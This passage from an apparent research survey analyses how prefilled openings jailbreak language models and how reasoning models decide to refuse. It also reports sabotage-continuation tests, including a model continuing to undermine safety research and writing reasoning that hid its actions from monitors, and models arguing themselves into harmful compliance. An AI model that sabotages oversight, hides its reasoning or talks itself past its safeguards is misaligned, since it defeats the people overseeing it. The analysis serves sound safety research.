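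However, rates close to 100% can hide real differences. The best-strategy rate for the original Qwen3 models fell from 81.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55.3% at 14 billion, then rose back to 81.6% at 32 billion. Larger models may therefore be a little more resistant than smaller ones in the same family, but not reliably enough for size to count as protection.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was one of two large reasoning models that resisted prefilling better than the rest. In the main test on such models, the supplied opening came at the start of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B then usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and refused. Only 25.1% of requests succeeded in any of 115 tries. When Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and supplied the opening of the final answer instead, every request succeeded at least once. The model's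 resistance evidently depended on being able to reason before it answered.

Openings tailored to a particular model were also more effective. With the reasoning left intact, they succeeded on 92.2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking. The Qwen figure rose to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. The table's low figures for these two models come from generic openings, so developers shouldn't treat them as upper limits.

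The 32.4% figure for Qwen3-Next Thinking also needs caution because it depends heavily on the rule that both judges must rate the same response as harmful. Alone, one judge gave a best-strategy rate of 87.7% and the other 97.2%. In most of the reasoning models, successful attacks put nearly all the harmful content in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successes because the harmful part was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. Two judges could easily disagree about such responses, which may explain part of the gap between the joint and individual rates.

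Skipping the reasoning reduced performance. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on a mathematics benchmark, but almost all kinds of opening lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points when the reasoning was empty. The harmful requests in the study mostly called for factual knowledge, which suffers less when reasoning is skipped. On harmful tasks that need a lot of reasoning, success rates or answer quality might therefore be lower.

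### What providers can and can't block

Anthropic's newer models do not accept prefilled responses. According to the company's prompting guide, this restriction started with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, and a request that ends with a partly written response now returns an error. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the restriction still applies to Anthropic's latest models. Earlier models still accept prefilling, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which remains on the company's list of current models.

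Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction is that its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Safety may also have played a part, but the documentation doesn't mention attacks or give any other evidence for that. The restriction is not universal. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' interfaces support prefilling.

Some of the recommended replacements for prefilling move the developer's text into the prompt. For instance, to resume an interrupted response, a developer should now quote the unfinished text in a new user message and ask the model to continue. A prompt probe can take account of this text, which it can't do with a prefilled opening.

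Anthropic has restricted other kinds of outside control. The migration guide tells developers to leave out the temperature and related sampling settings, and some values return an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on the encrypted records of a model's reasoning, which developers send back with each new message in a conversation. If someone has edited the messages before such a record, the interface rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the record. The check's stated purpose is to hinder the unauthorised use of Claude's reasoning to train another model. As a side effect, it should make it harder to place a model's existing reasoning in an altered conversation.

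All these restrictions work because Anthropic runs the models on servers that it or its partners control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs the decoding loop themselves, so they can put any text into the response before the model computes the next token. They can also switch off input and output filters. The only remaining protection is what the model learned in training, such as a tendency to stop after a harmful start.

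Editing an open-weight model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with this method, using edited versions of three models. With five ordinary tries per request, the edited models gave harmful responses to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests. An open-weight model that resisted every supplied opening would still be vulnerable to editing, although its resistance would block a simpler attack.

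When a closed model's interface rejects prefilling, outsiders can't write the opening of a response, but this doesn't change what the model would do after a bad opening. The model can still sample a bad opening itself, so developers, and evaluators with special access, have reason to keep testing how it continues from one.

### Tests that begin partway through misbehaviour

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has used this idea to study sabotage by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through many successive actions. Its evaluators test whether a model working as a research agent in an AI company would undermine safety research. One test checks whether the model takes opportunities for sabotage unprompted. The other, a continuation test, places the model partway through a task in which the earlier reasoning and actions have already begun a sabotage attempt.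 Kirk, Souly and colleagues applied both tests to four Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview before its release, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, includes results from a continuation test of this kind. A LessWrong post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, quotes the figures. An early version of the model actively continued the attempt to compromise research in 12% of cases, and a later version did so in 7%. The rate was 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

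The system card also compared the models' reasoning with what they then did or wrote. The two didn't match in 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, which suggests concealment. The share was 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning could therefore miss many cases of continued sabotage, at least in Mythos Preview.

A model's tendency to continue varies with the kind of misbehaviour, so one continuation test can't replace the others. The system card describes another test, in which Anthropic restarted transcripts of ordinary coding work from its coding agent, Claude Code, under two prefilling conditions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6 in both. Yet Mythos Preview was the more likely of the two to continue sabotage.

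Simple prefilling may supply only a few words, while these sabotage tests can supply a long record of reasoning and actions. An agent also usually receives new input after each action, such as a program's output. A probe could read the model's state again at that point, as it could between the turns of a conversation.

### How much a forced start reveals

One objection is that the model didn't begin the sabotage and might never have done so. Language models learn to continue text in the manner in which it began, so a continuation rate of 7% might measure consistency with the supplied text more than any inclination to cause harm. On this view, only the unprompted test measures natural behaviour, and the continuation test shows how a model behaves after someone has tampered with its output.

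The reply is that natural behaviour includes rare starts. Let $o$ stand for an opening of some fixed length. The overall chance of harm is then a sum over all possible openings:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_o P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$$

Prefilling sets $o$ by hand, so it can measure only the second factor. But when the first factor is small, we may learn almost nothing about the second from ordinary testing.

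If a model would make a harmful start once in 100,000 runs and then continue it in 7% of cases, evaluators would need about 300,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing one such start, and about 4.3 million for a 95% chance of seeing one that continues. With a forced start, a few hundred runs give a usable estimate of the 7% continuation rate. In 100 million real runs, the model would be expected to start and continue about 70 times. A developer would want to know about even this low rate if each case were serious sabotage.

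I find the reply convincing only for starts that could plausibly happen.

If a model gives each token of a ten-token opening a probability of 0.1, it will produce that opening about once in ten billion responses. What follows the opening matters a great deal to an attacker, who can supply it directly, but adds almost nothing to the rate of harm in ordinary use. Many of the more elaborate openings in attack studies are probably similarly unlikely, so a 90% success rate after them doesn't show how often a model fails when it writes its own opening.

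Supplied text can also differ from what the model would have written, so a prefilling test can overestimate or underestimate how often the model would continue into harm after its own slip. The model may follow a supplied opening into harm that it would have avoided after a slip in its own words. It may also stop because it treats the supplied text as a sign of tampering, so a low continuation rate does not fully establish that the model would stop after its own slip.

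Better choices of opening would reduce both problems. Evaluators can collect harmful openings that the model itself rarely produces, for example by sampling a very large number of responses, and then restart the model from each one many times. If they have access to token probabilities, they can also compute how likely the model is to write a given opening, which takes a single pass over the text. Multiplying that probability by the continuation rate gives the opening's contribution to harm in ordinary use. This is only a lower bound on the total harm, because the model could also go wrong after other openings, including slightly different wordings of the same one.

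## Reasoning models: refusal decided during the chain of thought

GPT-OSS-120B resisted most supplied openings as long as it could reason before it answered. In any reasoning model, the chain of thought becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer. With $x$ for the prompt and $c$ for a chain, the chance of refusal is an average over all the chains the model might write:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid x,c)$$

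A chat model that doesn't reason first has to start either refusing or complying at its first token. For reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues distinguish three points at which refusal can become almost certain or almost impossible: before, during or after the reasoning. If the outcome is settled before the reasoning, the last factor in the formula is about the same for every likely chain. If it is settled during the reasoning, the factor is close to 1 after some chains and close to 0 after others. If it is still open when the reasoning ends, the same chain can lead to refusal on one run and compliance on another.

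### What fixing the chain does to the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. No safety training is documented for that stage. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger Qwen3 model in a similar way. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught it to reason about a safety policy.

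The main dataset contains 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five benchmarks. To compare variances, the researchers added 500 borderline requests, because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused much of the main set. They sampled five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. A judge model without access to the chain scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing compliance. If the chain affects the answer, the 25 answers to a request should vary more than the five answers that share a chain.

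| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the chain of thought fixed cut the standard deviation by about half in the two DeepSeek models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. The remaining variation must come from the step from chain to answer or from noise in the judge. GPT-OSS-20B has almost none left, so its chain nearly always determines its answer. In the DeepSeek models, the same chain can still lead to quite different answers.

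Some of this reduction would appear even if the chain had no influence, because a set of five scores tends to vary less than a set of 25. For a request that gets a compliant answer once in 25 tries, this effect alone would cut the average standard deviation by almost half. Individual requests give stronger evidence of the chain's influence. For one request about identity theft, five chains from the distilled Llama model had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ten answers sampled after each chain all got the same score. This pattern would almost never arise by chance across fifty answers.

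GPT-OSS-20B's low standard deviation for a given request is harder to interpret. The model may settle most outcomes before it reasons, but it could also reach the same conclusion through a different chain of thought each time.

### One opening sentence against another

To locate the decisive part of a chain, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the model the request and the first sentence of an existing chain, then the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, the model wrote ten new versions of the rest of the chain and the answer. The researchers tested the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B on 32 requests each. They chose requests whose outcome varied widely between chains but hardly at all among answers that followed the same chain.

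In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation disappeared early in the chain, often after the first sentence. For the identity theft request, two similar sentences led to very different results. Over 15 runs each, the average compliance score was 0.98 after a sentence containing "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 after one containing "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same sentences produced a similar gap in the distilled Qwen model, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher.

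The compliant sentence takes up the task, while the refusing one describes a request from somebody else. The other published examples fit this pattern fairly well. Eight of them mention a user or another person who "is asking", and the Llama model's average score never exceeded 0.07 after these. Scores varied much more after sentences that took up the task, from 0.18 to 0.99.

Two of the five chains of thought sampled for the identity theft request led to compliance, so a forecast made before the chain began could hardly improve on an estimate of about a 40% chance of compliance. After the chain's first sentence, the outcome was nearly certain.

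In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually over the whole chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn the form of its teacher's deliberation without the function. But GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice the size of the distilled Llama model, so the training method may not be the cause of the difference. Because the researchers selected requests for their sensitivity to the chain, the experiment doesn't measure how common such requests are.

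Evidence from the model's activations also suggests that the written chain matters. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations of the distilled Llama model to push it from refusal towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new chain under the same push. The new chain alone, without the push, preserved 48% of that last effect. So a refusing chain makes the refusal somewhat harder to reverse, and a compliant chain can lead the model to comply even without the push.

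### A refusal signal that drops at the end of the reasoning

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked signs of refusal inside the model along the whole chain of thought. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples, which were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, using the last layer's activations at the final token of the marker that closes the reasoning. The probe classified over 95% of held-out cases correctly. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

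In poorly aligned models, including the two small DeepSeek models, the probe's refusal score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly at the closing marker, and the model complied. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

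Several interventions support the idea that the failure arises near the end of the reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. They also traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, although the researchers warn that such changes can damage other abilities.

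The high score during the reasoning is less convincing evidence that the model intended to refuse. The probe's training data contained no harmful request with a compliant answer, so the probe may have learned to recognise harmful requests instead. It also contained no examples from the middle of a chain of thought. The low score at the end is more convincing because the probe was trained on that position and the request was still harmful.

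### A refusal signal that drops at the first reasoning token

DeepSeek's distilled models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright". In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the group that ran the steering experiment) found a loss of refusal at exactly this point. They compared three distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families.

The researchers derived one refusal vector per layer from each chat model by switching off attention heads that contribute to refusal and recording how the activations changed. These vectors also affected the distilled models. In the distilled Llama model, pushing the activations along the vectors lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, and pushing them the opposite way raised it to 75%. To measure the refusal signal at a given token, the researchers took the dot product of each layer's activations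 with that layer's refusal vector and averaged the results over all layers.

While the models processed a harmful prompt, the signal was partly similar in both members of a pair. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat model but fell sharply in the reasoning model. Yang and colleagues call this fall onset refusal collapse. They measured how much the gap between the two models widened at this step, as a percentage of the signal's average size. Over 100 harmful prompts, the increase was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, and only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

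Forcing the reasoning to start with the word "Safety" cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen model. Adding the refusal vectors at only that first position worked about as well. An artificial token, trained for safety and placed just before the reasoning, reduced the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%, but with a token trained in the same way for the start of the prompt, they were 41.9% and 64.9%.

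These experiments show that a small change at the start of the reasoning can have a large effect on the answer, as in the sentence experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues. They don't establish that "Okay" itself suppresses refusal, because runs that ended in refusal usually began with the same word, and in the Llama model the signal also dropped on harmless prompts. Replacing "Okay" with "Safety" removes the habitual word but also introduces a new idea, and separating the two effects would require a test with a neutral word. Part of the gap between paired models may also reflect the different words they had just written.

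### Whether the findings conflict

Both studies of refusal signals include the distilled Llama model and the smaller distilled Qwen model, so a difference between models can't explain why one study found the drop at the end of the reasoning and the other found it at the start.

But the two signals differ. Yin and colleagues' probe reads only the last layer and may mostly detect that a request is harmful. Yang and colleagues' measure covers all layers and uses vectors from heads involved in refusing. Both measurements could therefore be right if a model loses much of its tendency to refuse at the first token, continues to represent the request as harmful throughout the reasoning, and stops carrying that information forward at the closing marker.

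The behaviour of the distilled Llama model fits an early loss of refusal better, at least for the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected. If the first sentence makes compliance nearly certain, a drop in a probe's score hundreds of tokens later can't mark when the outcome was settled, though it may be a late sign of that outcome. The interventions near the end show that the outcome can still be changed there, but not that it is usually decided there. Deciding between these readings would require measuring both signals on the same chains and resampling the answer from each sentence.

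Other differences do seem to come from the models themselves. GPT-OSS-20B decided gradually whether to refuse the selected requests, and Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had no clear cliff. All these results come from open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and may not hold for much larger commercial ones.

### How early the outcome can be predicted

If the first sentences often settle the outcome, a monitor shouldn't need the whole chain. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained linear probes on activations from the chain to predict whether the answer would be safe. They tested DeepSeek's distilled models and the s1.1 family, which learned to reason from 1,000 science and mathematics examples. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if most predicted refusals are correct and the probe finds most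 of the actual refusals.

On s1.1-7B, a probe given the complete chain scored 69 out of 100, compared with 52 for a language model reading the text and 27 for guessing at the base rate. Human readers also did worse than the probe, since the model may call a request illegal in its chain and still give a harmful answer. As the probe received more of the chain, its score rose steadily from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction required about half the chain.

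Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that refusal could be predicted much earlier. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe predicted refusal from the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 to 0.95. A control given only the identity of that token did little better than chance. Most of the information that predicted refusal had appeared at the very end of the prompt.

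Ri and colleagues also cut chains short and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 for full agreement. After 20% of the chain, average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model. An average of 0.2 could mean that about 95% of the answers to each request agreed, or that about four-fifths of requests were settled and the rest were still split almost evenly.

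The results of Chan and colleagues and Ri and colleagues differ less than they appear to, because their accuracy measures aren't comparable. The s1.1 models had also received no safety training for their reasoning, so their outcomes may in fact have stayed undecided for longer.

Early prediction across many requests is also compatible with the findings of Yamaguchi and colleagues. Most requests have a nearly fixed outcome, which a probe can learn to recognise. For the minority whose outcome depends on the chain, the state before the chain is the same in every run, so a probe reading that state cannot distinguish the runs that will end in refusal from those that won't.

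Ri and colleagues also compared the models' answers with and without reasoning, using 32 samples per request in each condition. The majority outcome changed for at most 30% of requests. Reasoning tended to make the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, and to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. The GPT-OSS-20B result agrees with the prefilling results for the larger GPT-OSS model, which lost most of its resistance when it couldn't reason.

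### Models that argue themselves into compliance

A model can recognise early in its chain of thought that a request is harmful and still comply, without any pressure from the user. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied safety-trained models that developers had trained further on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics or code. On 313 direct harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. The cutoff for counting an answer as harmful was rather strict, at level 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

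In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained at least one sentence that justified not refusing, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional or that the question was hypothetical. More than 85% of these chains also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in reasoning, distinguishes between overriding a recognised need to refuse and reinterpreting the request as acceptable.

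Such a sentence might cause the compliance or merely justify it. To find out, Yong and Bach took 102 hand-labelled cases and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer argued for compliance, leaving the earlier text unchanged. The original sentences raised a measure of compliance in the activations by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed them by −0.2 and +0.1. The argument therefore changes the model's internal state. When the researchers raised perceived harmfulness again after such a sentence, the model refused more often.

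Other evidence suggests that the argument is often only part of the cause. In s1.1-7B, the activations already leaned towards compliance at the last prompt token, before the model had written any argument. Ri and colleagues found chains that swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 safety examples added to its training data, after which it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained arguments for complying. Such arguments may matter most when the model is already close to complying.

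The retraining result is also relevant to the refusal cliff. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the distilled Llama model on the 700 examples with the largest drops, which reduced harmful answers on one benchmark from 32% to 5%. They presented this as a benefit of choosing examples by the cliff. But they didn't compare it with fine-tuning on 700 random examples, and these models may simply need very little safety data.

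A harmful chain of thought doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. In one set of results in *SafeChain* (2025), a study of safety in reasoning models, 61% of unsafe chains had unsafe answers, compared with 4% of safe chains. In another set, the figures were 82% and 12%. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) likewise found that answers tended to become more harmful when the reasoning did, with little sign of recovery. A filter that stopped every unsafe chain would therefore also stop some that would have led to safe answers, although a user who can read the reasoning would already have the harmful text.

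## Harm that follows a safe or refusing opening

A response that opens with a refusal can still become harmful, although the worked example assumed otherwise. A developer therefore can't make a model safe just by controlling its first few words. A model can refuse and then answer anyway, put a warning in front of harmful instructions, or handle one part of a request safely and the next part badly. A long response might also drift from safe to unsafe content. In some of these cases the request was already dangerous, so a check of the prompt could have caught it, but in others the request was harmless.

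### A disclaimer followed by harmful detail

In an example from *Kelp*, a response begins with a disclaimer that the exercise is purely hypothetical and meant for defence. It then designs an imaginary experiment about cyber threats, and ends with technical steps for finding weaknesses in a system and accessing customer data. The filter's risk score was between 0.24 and 0.48 during the disclaimer, rose from 0.53 to 0.80 during the experiment, and stayed above 0.9 once the technical steps began.

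When harm follows a safe or refusing opening, the prompt usually shows the danger, because a model is unlikely to call an exercise defensive unless the request's purpose is in doubt. A prompt probe therefore has a signal to detect, though a hypothetical framing may lower its score. A filter that read only the first sentence of the response would miss the harm.

Opening a response with a disclaimer probably does little to prevent harmful content later in it. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a bare apology reduced harmful output from the Llama-2 base model less than an explicit refusal did. A disclaimer constrains the rest of the response even less than an apology does, because warnings followed by instructions are common in ordinary text, such as product manuals and chemistry textbooks.

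### A refusal followed by compliance

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on another streaming filter, describes a response that declines to help, turns in the same sentence to how people usually do what was asked, and then gives instructions. The danger was almost certainly visible in the prompt, since the model began by refusing.

Ordinary chat models mostly keep to a refusal once they have begun one. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, controlled how Llama-3-8B-Instruct began its answers to 300 harmful requests. A judge model rated 3.67% of the responses harmful after a refusing opening and 87% after a non-refusing one. When the model wrote its own opening, it refused at the start 90.67% of the time. Combining these figures gives

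$$P(\text{harm})\approx 0.9067\times 0.0367+0.0933\times 0.87\approx 0.033+0.081=0.114$$

By this estimate, nearly three in ten harmful responses would have opened with a refusal, because refusals are very common even though harm rarely follows one.

The measured total was only 8.7%, so at least one of the two forced-opening rates is probably too high for openings that the model writes itself. Depending on which rate is too high, refusing openings would account for 7% to 38% of the harmful responses. The 3.67% figure is also based on only 11 responses. Still, the worked example's assumption that a refusing opening never leads to harm looks too generous.

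Fine-tuning can make refusals much less reliable. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with only ten examples. One set paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other gave the assistant a new identity. They then cut the original model's refusals to various lengths and had the fine-tuned models continue them. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked the completions.

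Leong and colleagues found that even after a supplied refusal of 50 tokens, the fine-tuned models still gave around half as many unsafe responses as they did without one. So a model that responded unsafely to 80% of requests without the refusal would do so for about 40% with it. The model with a new identity generally did worse than the one trained on harmful answers. Adding a system prompt that asked for safe behaviour helped only a little.

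Both fine-tuned models had lost much of their ability to complete a refusal, but probes on their middle-layer representations of the prompt could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Kazdan and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but their results differed from those of Leong and colleagues, who had found the identity-trained model less reliable. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful answers, a refusing opening reduced the rate of harmful responses only from 96% to 78%, which is 81% of the original rate. After identity training, it reduced the rate from 73% to 5%, which is 7% of the original.

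The studies used different models and refusals, and Kazdan and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples instead of ten. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the gap. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that a refusal at the start can cause a later version of Llama Guard to rate a harmful response as safe, which would make the 2024 figures too low. Neither result shows how fine-tuned models behave in general.

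Models can also be trained to refuse first and then comply, as Kazdan and colleagues showed.

Some tests would miss harm that follows a refusing opening because they count any response containing a typical refusal phrase as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with the judgments of two models, using mostly harmless prompts. GPT-5 mini opened with a refusal phrase on 32.8% of prompts, but both judges agreed that it had refused on only 20.9%, because it often went on to answer. Counting phrases underestimated Claude Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model words its refusals more conversationally. The GPT-5 mini result suggests that refusing and then answering is fairly common, at least when the answer is harmless.

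### A safe answer to one part and an unsafe answer to the rest

If someone asks how a pin lock works and how to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed, a model could explain the lock and then give a plan for the break-in. Only the second half of the request is dangerous. A prompt probe gives the whole request a single score, which the harmless first half may lower.

It is unclear how often models split their answers like this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found full compliance with harmful requests in 17% of cases and partial compliance in 4%, so about a fifth of the compliant responses were partial. But partial compliance can also mean a vague answer to the whole request, and we can't tell from this label which part came first.

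A partly compliant response can still be safe. Lenin and colleagues classed 33,431 of the 478,532 responses in their first training set as mixed, meaning they partly refused and partly complied. Only 3,122 responses in the whole set began safely and became unsafe later, so more than 90% of the mixed responses must have been safe throughout or unsafe from the first word. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) handles such cases by treating refusal as an intermediate signal, then separately scoring how far a response legitimises the harmful aim and how far it enables it.

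### Unsafe answers to harmless prompts

A prompt probe has the least evidence of coming harm when the request is harmless. Language models have long produced unsafe text without an unsafe prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested early models without safety training, giving them only a start-of-text marker. In batches of 100 texts from GPT-2, the most toxic text scored 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

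The most careful figures for newer models come from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026). Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with content filters switched off. The annotators then labelled prompts and responses independently for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, rating the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Of the 396 prompts rated safe in all four categories, 32 (8%) got a response with some harmful content. The harm was low in 29 cases and medium in three.

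A perfect check of the prompts would have missed 23% of the 141 responses that contained harmful content, but none of the seven most severe. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover all categories and severity levels, so these figures don't estimate rates in everyday use.

One of the three medium cases began with a one-sentence statement that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The model agreed and explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones. Many readers would accept this explanation in an encyclopedia. The model added the violent detail without being asked, in the third sentence of a short answer, so this wasn't gradual drift.

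Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 600 public prompts and six models, with GPT-5 as the grader. The share of safe prompts that led to a harmful response ranged from 6.3% for GPT-4.1 to 14.0% for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses slightly more often to safe prompts (8.6%) than to harmful ones (7.4%). This may be because a safe prompt doesn't trigger a refusal.

However, these rates are probably much too high. Of the human-labelled responses that the grader marked as harmful, annotators marked only 23% as harmful. Some of the answers the grader flagged in the public test were accurate accounts of history.

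### Drift, or just more text

Mid-response drift could begin from a harmful or a harmless prompt. Lenin and colleagues illustrate it with a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is. Several paragraphs in, the answer starts explaining how to make the pesticide. They give no transcript and don't report how often such drift happens.

A longer response is more likely to contain an unsafe sentence even if nothing drifts. To separate the two effects, let

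$$q_t=P(\text{sentence } t \text{ is unsafe}\mid \text{sentences } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ are safe})$$

The chance that a response of $n$ sentences contains any unsafe sentence is then $1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-q_t)$. If $q_t$ is 0.1% for every sentence, this chance is 1% for ten sentences and 9.5% for a hundred. That increase comes from length alone and isn't drift, which requires $q_t$ to rise with $t$.

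Even a rising $q_t$ wouldn't prove drift, because it could also come from responses that open with a disclaimer and then go straight to the harmful part. Showing drift would also require evidence that harmfulness increases gradually within single responses. A flat average could still hide drift, because the riskiest responses turn unsafe early and drop out of the count, so the average for later sentences comes from safer responses.

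No published study seems to have measured $q_t$ for current chat models. The closest result comes from *TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models. With no added context, about 1% of outputs were harmful at lengths of 128 or 256 tokens, and about 14% at 1,024 tokens. If each stretch of text carried the same independent risk, the rate at 1,024 tokens would be only 4% to 8%. Something besides the extra text seems to matter, but it may not be drift, because a short limit may leave no room for a detailed harmful answer and diffusion models don't write from left to right.

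Older studies of toxic language disagree about length:

- *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (2022) found that average toxicity fell as continuations got longer, but these were typically under 20 tokens.
- *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that toxicity rose gradually with the length of the context in stories by OPT and LLaMA, two models without safety training.
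- *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) gave the model 20 prompts asking for insults. When the researchers asked for 100 words, the average response grew from 20 words to 74, while its toxicity score barely changed, from 0.478 to 0.463.

All three use automatic toxicity scores for whole texts, which don't show where the toxic part was. Insults are also a poor proxy for dangerous instructions, which may take several paragraphs to become useful.

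*SafeChain* found that unsafe responses from reasoning models tended to be longer than safe ones. Much of this difference could be because refusals are short.

Some evidence suggests that late drift is uncommon. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested safety classifiers on only the first part of each response. With 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-text score. If most unsafe responses turned harmful near the end, an early reading shouldn't work so well. But an average over all responses can hide a small group that turns late, and a classifier may recognise where a response is heading before any harm appears. In Lenin and colleagues' training set, only 2.2% of unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm, though many of the unsafe responses came from models with weakened safety training, which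 tend to start answering at once.

An example from *ADTGuard* (2026) shows why drift is hard to identify even in a single response. The 236-token response suggests ways to ridicule someone in harmless-sounding language. The filter's risk score first passed 0.5 at token 105, after four suggestions, and later reached 0.97. Because the filter scores everything written so far, its score can rise as evidence accumulates, even if the later suggestions are no more harmful than the first four.

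Findings on long inputs don't show whether a model becomes less safe partway through a single response. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all of a Llama model's responses were safe at first, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn. However, the simulated user sent a new message each turn. *LongSafety* (2025) varied the amount of text supplied with a request. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text got longer, while GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then changed little. In both studies, the added text was in the prompt, where a probe could read it.

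### Does the prompt's influence fade?

The most common explanation for drift is that a model attends less to its prompt as its response gets longer. If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, a 28-token prompt would receive 2.7% of it after 1,000 response tokens. Attention is uneven in practice, so researchers have tried to measure the effect directly.

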